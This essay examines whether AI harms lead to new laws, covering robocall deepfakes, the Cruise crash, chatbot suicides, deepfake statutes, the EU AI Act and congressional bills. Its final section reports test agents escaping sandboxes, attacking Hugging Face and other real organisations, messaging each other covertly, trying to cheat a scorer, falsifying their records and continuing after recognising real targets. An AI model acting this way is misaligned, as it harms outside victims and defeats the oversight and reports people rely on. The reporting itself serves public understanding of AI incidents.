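The record shows that governments sometimes act on warnings, but it suggests they tend to adopt whatever policy is ready and easy for them, even if it doesn't fit the event. If Anyone Builds It cites the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with them. The article suggests that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already wanted one. This may be true, but the same disaster could just as easily help politicians who wanted something worse.

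### Learning from crashes

Planes have crashed often enough, and for long enough, to support a permanent system of investigation, so aviation doesn't depend on one disaster to change everyone's mind. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes the rules. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. Analysts can compare a near miss with hundreds of others, so they can learn from it even if it frightened nobody.

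Much of this works without political will. A crash may be in the news for a week, but the investigation continues for a year or more, and airlines change their procedures after the public has stopped paying attention. Airlines also share an interest in the results, since passengers who see one company's plane crash may be afraid to fly with another.

If Anyone Builds It argues that AI companies can't yet learn like this, because they don't understand their systems well enough. It contrasts them with NASA, which lost three astronauts in a fire aboard the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal in January 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that the pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire much worse. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When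 an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside the model.

The comparison is fair as far as causes go, but people can learn to contain a failure they can't fully explain. A hospital can limit what a faulty system may do, and a company can add a monitor or cut off a model's internet access. This kind of learning improves when there are more failures to compare, as it has in aviation, so it works better under diffusion-led progress. Thousands of organisations using similar systems will have many failures to compare, if somebody collects the reports. A few laboratories working in secret will have fewer, and each may have to discover the same fault for itself.

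Even aviation's method of learning from crashes requires that the people who run the system survive each failure and can ground the planes afterwards. Society could use it to learn a great deal about AI systems that make mistakes or help criminals, but much less about a system capable of taking control permanently.

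## What the harms of deployed AI have changed in law

Aviation regulators have had about a century of crashes to learn from. Chatbots and driverless taxis have been in wide use for only a few years, but governments have already changed some rules after AI products hurt people. These changes are the best available evidence that institutions learn from deployment, provided that the harm caused them. A rule introduced soon after a scandal may have been planned before it.

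### Four tests of causation

An incident can't cause a rule that officials had already adopted, so the first check is the order of events. This check rules out very little, because many incidents precede any given law. It can also be hard to say when a harm began. If a law follows the hundredth case of some abuse, the response looks slower when measured from the first case than from the hundredth.

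The second test is whether the law, or the people who debated it, mention the incident. A mention is helpful but not conclusive, since politicians often cite sympathetic victims to support bills they already wanted. The lack of a mention isn't conclusive either, since dry official documents can leave out a case that moved the lawmakers.

The third is whether a draft of the rule existed before the incident. If one did, the incident can at most have hastened the rule, changed its content or won it some votes. Kingdon would expect most successful rules to have an earlier draft.

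The last test is whether comparable places without the incident adopted much the same rule at about the same time. If they did, the incident probably made little difference. But legislators in California read about a death in Florida on the same day as legislators in Florida do, so neither state's response is evidence of what would have happened if nobody had died.

### Two responses within about three weeks

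On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to stay at home and "save your vote". Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted calls, so callers need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling took effect immediately.

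The FCC ruled soon after the fake call of 21 January 2024, but it had been considering the question since November 2023, when it opened an inquiry and wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law on robocalls. Five days before the call, the attorneys general of 26 states urged it to confirm this, and nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed the idea. In 2023, a federal appeals court had also described an artificial voice as one that could come from AI. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), cites a news report about the call in a footnote, and Commissioner Geoffrey Starks described the call in his own statement.

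The chair of the FCC proposed the ruling about a week after the call. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the proposal as a response to both the call and the attorneys general. That seems right, and the call probably sped up a ruling that was coming anyway.

The ruling may not have changed the legal status of the fake call, because the 1991 law already covered recorded messages, whatever produced the voice. The FCC had used that law to fine two men about $5.1 million over robocalls meant to discourage people from voting in 2020. The ruling mattered more for AI systems that talk with the person who answers, because a business might otherwise have claimed that such a system was equivalent to a live agent. In August 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed further rules on AI calls, this time through the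 slower procedure for making new rules.

The other quick response followed an injury. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. VentureBeat's *GM driverless car subsidiary Cruise suspended by California DMV* quotes the department as saying that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the full video several times at the meeting, but the California Highway Patrol, which also attended, supported the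 DMV's account.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It didn't need a new law, because existing regulations let it act at once when a company's vehicles are unsafe or the company has misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In the suspension order, the DMV wrote that Cruise's omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

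Both the crash and the way Cruise reported it led to the suspension. Two months earlier, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV had only asked the company to halve its fleet. Waymo operated similar taxis in the same city and kept its permits. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it might have faced a milder penalty. Cruise was no more open with the federal government. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, technical problems kept the relevant part of the video from playing at a meeting with the national road safety agency. Cruise gave the agency the full video that day, but left the dragging out of its written report and never corrected it. The company later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

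Milder warnings had achieved less. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked another state agency to impose safety requirements before allowing more robotaxis. The agency approved the expansion in August 2023, less than two months before the serious injury.

California adopted general new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, 939 days after the Cruise crash. From July 2026, police officers could issue a notice when they saw a driverless car break a traffic law, and the manufacturer had to respond within 72 hours. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also disclose more about collisions, system failures and vehicles that get stuck. These are sensible lessons from the Cruise case. But the same rules also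 allow driverless trucks on California's roads, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains, and the state would have needed new rules for trucks even without the crash.

### A death in Florida and a law in California

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself on 28 February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a companion chatbot. The public learned of this about eight months later, when his mother sued the company that made the chatbot. She claimed that it had encouraged him to "come home" seconds before his death.

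California responded with SB 243. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the bill to 30 January 2025, 100 days after the lawsuit. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

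Of the new laws considered here, SB 243 has the strongest causal link to an incident. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, as writing that the Florida death made the danger evident. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards* adds that Setzer's mother testified at several hearings. The claim to be first in the nation is doubtful, because New York had passed its own law on companion chatbots earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Setzer lived in neither state, so legislators across the country may have been reacting to the same death, or they may already have been worried about these products.

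The two deaths made the bill very hard to vote against, but they had less effect on its content. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have prohibited reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits. Industry groups opposed the bill, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, which thought parts of it violated the right to free speech. The Assembly narrowed the requirements, added exemptions and removed the audits. In August 2025, while the bill was still pending, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Padilla wrote to every member about the case. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, without restoring the audits.

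### Sexual deepfakes in the United States and Europe

In October 2023 a boy at a Texas school used AI to make fake nude images of Elliston Berry, who was 14. She became one of the best-known advocates of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images that AI has created or altered. It also requires social media and similar platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The President signed it on 19 May 2025, nearly 600 days after the incident, and platforms had another year to set up the removal process.

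In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*, Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the bill, named Berry and three other people whose "powerful voices drove this legislation forward". The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025) describes AI as exposing a gap in the law and doesn't mention any individual victim in its case for legislation. Read alone, the report would suggest that a general trend caused the law, rather than the people Cruz credited.

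Berry and the others probably got a federal law passed sooner than it would otherwise have been. They had help from the First Lady and faced unusually little opposition, since Meta, Google, TikTok and more than 100 other organisations supported the bill. By the time Congress acted, 30 states had laws that explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) traces state laws on real intimate images back 12 years, and in 2022 Congress had allowed victims of such images to sue. Counting from about 2017, when sexual deepfakes began circulating, the federal response took more than seven years.

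The Act may also fail to make platforms remove deepfakes, which was one of its aims. The criminal provisions refer separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal provisions mention only the former. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could therefore decide that the removal provisions don't cover deepfakes, although it also gives good reasons to read the law the other way.

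The European Union acted after a larger scandal involving Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, did not include a ban on making such images, but the final package did. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

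The ban was added between the first draft and the last, and the Grok scandal is the obvious explanation. Europe might eventually have acted without it; Britain had announced plans to ban "nudification" apps in December 2025, shortly before the scandal. But a suitable bill was already before the legislature when the scandal broke, so supporters of a ban could add a clause to it and avoid the years that a separate law would have taken.

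| Incident | Measure | Days until it applied | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden call, 21 January 2024 | FCC ruling, 8 February 2024 | 18 | A 1991 law and an open inquiry |
| Cruise crash, 2 October 2023 | Permit suspension, 24 October 2023 | 22 | The power to suspend at once |
| Grok images, about 1 January 2026 | EU ban, 2 December 2026 | About 335 | A package of amendments before the legislature |
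| Death of Sewell Setzer, 28 February 2024 | SB 243, 1 January 2026 | 673 | No state law on companion chatbots |
| Fake images of Elliston Berry, October 2023 | Criminal provisions, 19 May 2025 | Nearly 600 | State laws and a federal right to sue |
| The same | Removal duties, 19 May 2026 | About 960 | The same |

Agencies acted within weeks when they had the authority to do so, while legislatures needed about a year or more. The severity of the harm doesn't explain the differences in speed. The legal response took 18 days after a phone call that may not have changed any votes, and almost two years after the death of a child. Six measures are too few to establish a general pattern, especially since the table leaves out harms that led to no rule.

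### Rules that came before the harm

The EU's AI Act includes rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules were a response more to a popular product than to any injury, and no disaster prompted them.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose. A system for screening job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach didn't suit a model that could do both, and during 2022 the governments of the member states worked on provisions for general-purpose systems. They agreed on a text on 6 December 2022, only six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have had much influence on it. The text left most of the details for later.

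Millions of people had used chatbots by June 2023, and the European Parliament's version that month was far more specific about the models behind them. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, partly to protect their own young AI companies. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules. Every provider has to publish or supply certain information about its models. A provider whose model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train must normally also assess the largest risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, 976 days after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

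ChatGPT's release probably made the rules broader and kept them binding against the wishes of three large countries, though it can't have created the idea for them, since a draft already existed. Governments elsewhere also turned to the subject in 2023. China had rules for public generative AI services in force by August of that year, but the US Congress passed nothing comparable.

This case supports the hope that society learns from deployed AI, although supporters of that hope usually describe learning from harm. Europeans used a new product, saw what it could do and, without waiting for chatbots to injure people, wrote rules for later products that might be more dangerous. The release of ChatGPT arguably served as a warning shot for some legislators, even though most of its users were impressed rather than alarmed.

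It also shows what would be lost if companies stopped releasing their best models. If the employee's account of Anthropic's model is correct, an equally capable chatbot existed in May 2022, while European governments were drafting their text. It had no effect on them because they didn't know about it, and the capability mattered politically only once people could try it.

Rules that precede harm have their own weakness, because it is hard to tell whether they work. The effect of the Cruise suspension was easy to see because the taxis were off the road. If no general-purpose model causes a catastrophe in Europe in the next five years, it will be hard to know whether the AI Act prevented one or whether none would have happened anyway.

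### Counting incidents

If more harm leads to more rules, it would be useful to know how much harm there is. Stanford University's AI Index, using the AI Incident Database, reports 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds many more by automatically searching news articles.

Neither number measures harm. A joke that went wrong and a death each add one to the total. The fake Biden call reached thousands of people but counts as one incident. Since both numbers rely on news coverage, they miss harms that victims keep to themselves, as many people would if a classmate made nude images of them. Other harms enter the counts very late. Anyone who counted chatbot deaths in the summer of 2024 would have missed Setzer's, because the lawsuit hadn't yet made it public.

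A rising count of incidents is particularly hard to interpret. Far more people now use AI, so incidents could rise even if each use became safer. After a famous case, journalists also look for others like it, and families recognise what happened to them. The count then rises because society is paying more attention, which is good, but the count alone doesn't distinguish this from an increase in harm.

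Compulsory reports should be better. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data on how often they refer users to crisis services. California's new vehicle rules require reports of failures that newspapers would never cover, such as a car that stops in the road. These reports should allow comparisons between companies and across years, but they still depend on companies being honest. Cruise was legally required to describe its crash, and it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

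### A thousand bills and a letter from the White House

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that American state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies and wants a single national standard to replace state laws, so a large number helps its case. The total is also a poor measure of how much legislators have learned, since it counts a bill to study AI in schools the same as a bill to regulate the most powerful models.

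Utah's HB 286 failed for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who had worked at Google, proposed the bill in 2026. It covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with widely used chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. Employees who reported dangers would have gained a right to sue.

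The bill passed a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate, also a Republican, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the letter helped to stop it, which is likely, though bills also die in state senates without federal opposition.

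In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things affect a primary, so this is weak evidence that voters wanted the bill, but it suggests that a Republican can oppose the White House on AI and still win the party's nomination. Industry pressure doesn't always succeed either. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

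HB 286 combined protection for children with precautions against much larger dangers, perhaps in the hope that support for the first would carry the second, but it did not. Federal proposals to override state AI laws have also tended to spare rules that protect minors, while some would have blocked state rules on transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Lawmakers can hear testimony from the parents of children who have already been hurt, but not from victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so this pattern is what Birkland's work on focusing events would suggest.

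### Do these lessons carry over to catastrophic risks?

The best argument that the harms of deployed AI prepare the law for more dangerous systems is that institutions built to deal with ordinary harms can be reused. A regulator that has learned to demand a complete video, compare it with a company's written account and punish a false report could use the same skills after a much more dangerous accident. A Utah proposal would have sent reports of safety incidents to the state's existing AI policy office, which had begun with more ordinary work. In Europe, the AI Act, which covered uses such as assessing job applicants and medical devices, gave legislators a place to put rules on general-purpose models, and later a quick way to add a ban. Without it, they would have had to start from scratch in 2023.

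People who deal with ordinary harms from AI also learn how the technology works, whatever the size of the harm. A lawyer who has sued a chatbot company knows which internal records to ask for, and a legislator who has heard a company call a simple safeguard impossible may be more sceptical of the next such claim.

The rules require consent before a call, the removal of an image within 48 hours and a referral to a crisis line. These measures suit harms that affect one person at a time, but they would be useless against an AI system that had copied itself to computers around the world or an engineered virus that had begun to spread.

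Several of these rules also don't regulate how companies build AI. The FCC's ruling applies to callers, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to people who publish images and to the platforms that carry them. A government could enforce both perfectly without examining a model or asking what a laboratory was doing with its newest one. If the main danger is a system that pursues goals nobody intended, these laws have given officials almost no practice in dealing with it.

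Narrow harms may draw attention away from larger ones. Legislators have limited time, and a vote against sexual deepfakes lets them tell voters that they have acted on AI. The EU's 2026 amendments, for example, banned AI-generated intimate imagery but also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. The postponement was in the original proposal, so the ban didn't cause it, but the ban probably made the package easier to defend.

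Attention to one AI risk need not reduce attention to another, though. In a single session, California's legislature passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, and SB 243, on chatbots and children. The governor signed SB 243 two weeks after SB 53. Concern about chatbots may even have helped SB 53 pass, by making every member think about AI.

The habit of investigation seems most likely to carry over, but even that depends on where the failure happens. The Cruise crash injured a woman on a public street, emergency workers were there, and a second agency knew about the dragging. When the company's account was incomplete, the DMV had another source. A regulator investigating an accident inside a laboratory might have only the company's account.

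## The laboratory incidents of 2026 and the political response

In July 2026 AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, on 16 July, but it did not know whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it.

Until then, the fear that AI progress inside laboratories would deprive society of warnings had been mostly theoretical. A model that OpenAI never meant to release did much of the damage in the breach. No customer could have complained about the model, but the breach still led to a bill in Congress within days. Other incidents that came to light soon afterwards are less reassuring, because their victims had apparently noticed nothing.

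### Two months of signs inside OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of comparable scale. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that stop its products from helping hackers, because it wanted to know the most the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct access to the internet.

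In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble back to 8 May, when an agent in training received a task that it couldn't do without files from the internet. It tried to get online and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team had seen some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents taking the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept going until they overloaded an internal service, which went down late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service.

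OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI grants that, in hindsight, some of them could have led it to respond sooner, and that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the importance of the agents' messages to one another. The signs surely look clearer now than they did in June, but they reached the people best placed to interpret them, and the tests continued, much as Gwern's account of normalized faults would predict.

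OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to leave each other messages. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

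Some of the agents' tasks were impossible because they required exploiting a weakness that couldn't be exploited. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check that they had found the answer honestly. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's first public account had described a search for the answers themselves. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

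Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands inside Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. Nobody was hurt, and little lasting damage has been reported.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained falsifications, all of them small. Investigators rely heavily on these records, so an agent that could falsify them well would make the next incident much harder to reconstruct.

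### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, partly with its own AI tools. When it disclosed the attack, it had not yet identified the model behind the agents, as eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert. By then, agents had gained extensive control over part of the company's research systems. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

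OpenAI might well have discovered the breach without Hugging Face's help, since the alert came from OpenAI's own tools. But Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then, and its findings helped OpenAI recognise what its own agents had done. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face for this in its first statement, but did not describe the missed signs of May and June, which the public learned about in August.

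The outside review doesn't settle how OpenAI missed the signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked for an analysis of events between 7 and 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give the official starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. They spent six days at the company and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. Their findings are good evidence of how OpenAI's agents behaved, but the history of the missed signs rests on the company's own account.

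### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. The company found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the test environment.

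The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four test runs it attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

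Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and points out that its newest model behaved best. The misconfiguration makes the models' mistake more understandable, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents under different conditions can't show that newer models are safer.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected the break-in. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have looked when it did, and these organisations might never have found out.

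A similar incident occurred in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent in an internal test was looking up public spending on medicine. The agent got past blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public, including aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

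| Incident | When it began | When the developer found it | When the public learned | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over an internal service at OpenAI | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | By 26 August | Up to 61 days |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July for the breach, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's part |
| First of Anthropic's three incidents | April | 24 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
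| Breach of the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 84 days to the government, 98 to the public |

The Medicare delay had several causes. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach, during a review of billions of training and test runs, and another 29 or more to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed its report to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The figure of 84 days comes from the Australian prime minister. In Australian time it is 83, because the agent got in early on 19 June.

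Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order the emails and text messages released in November, which show that the government was slow too. Staff opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the flaw four days later. They rated the incident low impact. The prime minister's office heard of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. By then the portal was offline, so the usual reason for secrecy, stopping others from exploiting the flaw, was much weaker.

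On 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that this was by design, since cases affecting outsiders go through a slower process. Delay can protect a victim that hasn't yet repaired its systems, but it also means that incidents with outside victims, which matter most to the public, may be disclosed last.

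Of the organisations broken into in these cases, only Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, is known to have noticed the break-in. The usual victim may be more like the Medicare portal. The table probably understates the problem, because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

### Companies stop and start again

OpenAI shut down the hacking test on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. For two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra*, it paused the training that prepares new models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it again stopped training its latest models. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had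 shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training, which Anthropic says covered only its riskier training environments.

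These pauses count as restraint, since the companies lost time in a race, and OpenAI admitted that its new controls would slow research. But most lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to develop AI more slowly, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two days later President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would ruin them.

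### A bill that misses the breach behind it

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to act after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, so the department might first tell a company to disable one ability or restrict access, and order a complete shutdown only if that was not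 enough. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

The bill would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and are offered by a company to others. It would cover only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model. As written, the bill would probably cover none of the incidents in the table. A government lawyer could argue that a test stops being a test once the agents attack a real company, but it would be odd for the bill to need that argument to cover the very event its sponsors cited.

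The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers test for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they might test less if they had to report it every time they succeeded. But the exclusion also leaves the bill focused on deployed products, even though the breach had just shown that an internal model could attack outsiders.

The breach may have determined the date of the bill more than its content. The order of events is consistent with the breach having caused the bill, and the sponsors cited it as a reason. But they also said that Anthropic's newest models had alarmed the Department of Commerce, and they had probably started drafting earlier, since two days is very little time to write detailed thresholds and penalties.

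### The FRONTIER Act and its earlier draft

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft the two had released in June. That was before the breach, so the breach can't have supplied the basic idea. Some accounts date the FRONTIER Act itself to June as well, but its House bill number comes after the Kill Switch Act's, which indicates that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July or later.

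The bill would require audits and safety assessments, and a new Commerce Department official could license independent organisations to carry them out. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because it covers internal use, this bill is far more relevant than the Kill Switch Act to AI progress inside laboratories. The Secretary would still need to know what was happening inside a laboratory before using the power.

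The original draft of the bill would have stopped states from adding certain duties of their own. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

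This is roughly how Kingdon would expect an event to affect policy. Specialists already had a proposal, the breach drew attention to the problem, and an election then strengthened one sponsor's position. It isn't possible to say how much each contributed to the new provisions. Company heads' call for a slower pace probably also helped.

### Other bills and an inquiry

Members of Congress had made several more proposals by mid-September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited the breach, would have a federal agency write standards for tracking and controlling AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

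Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had three AI safety bills but no timetable for a vote on any of them. The House had one week left before its election recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

The breach persuaded members of both parties that something was wrong, but they disagreed on whether the remedy was an off switch, an auditor, a lawsuit or a ban. Each proposal assumes a different danger. An off switch helps only if the company notices what the model is doing, and OpenAI already had the means to stop its test in June.

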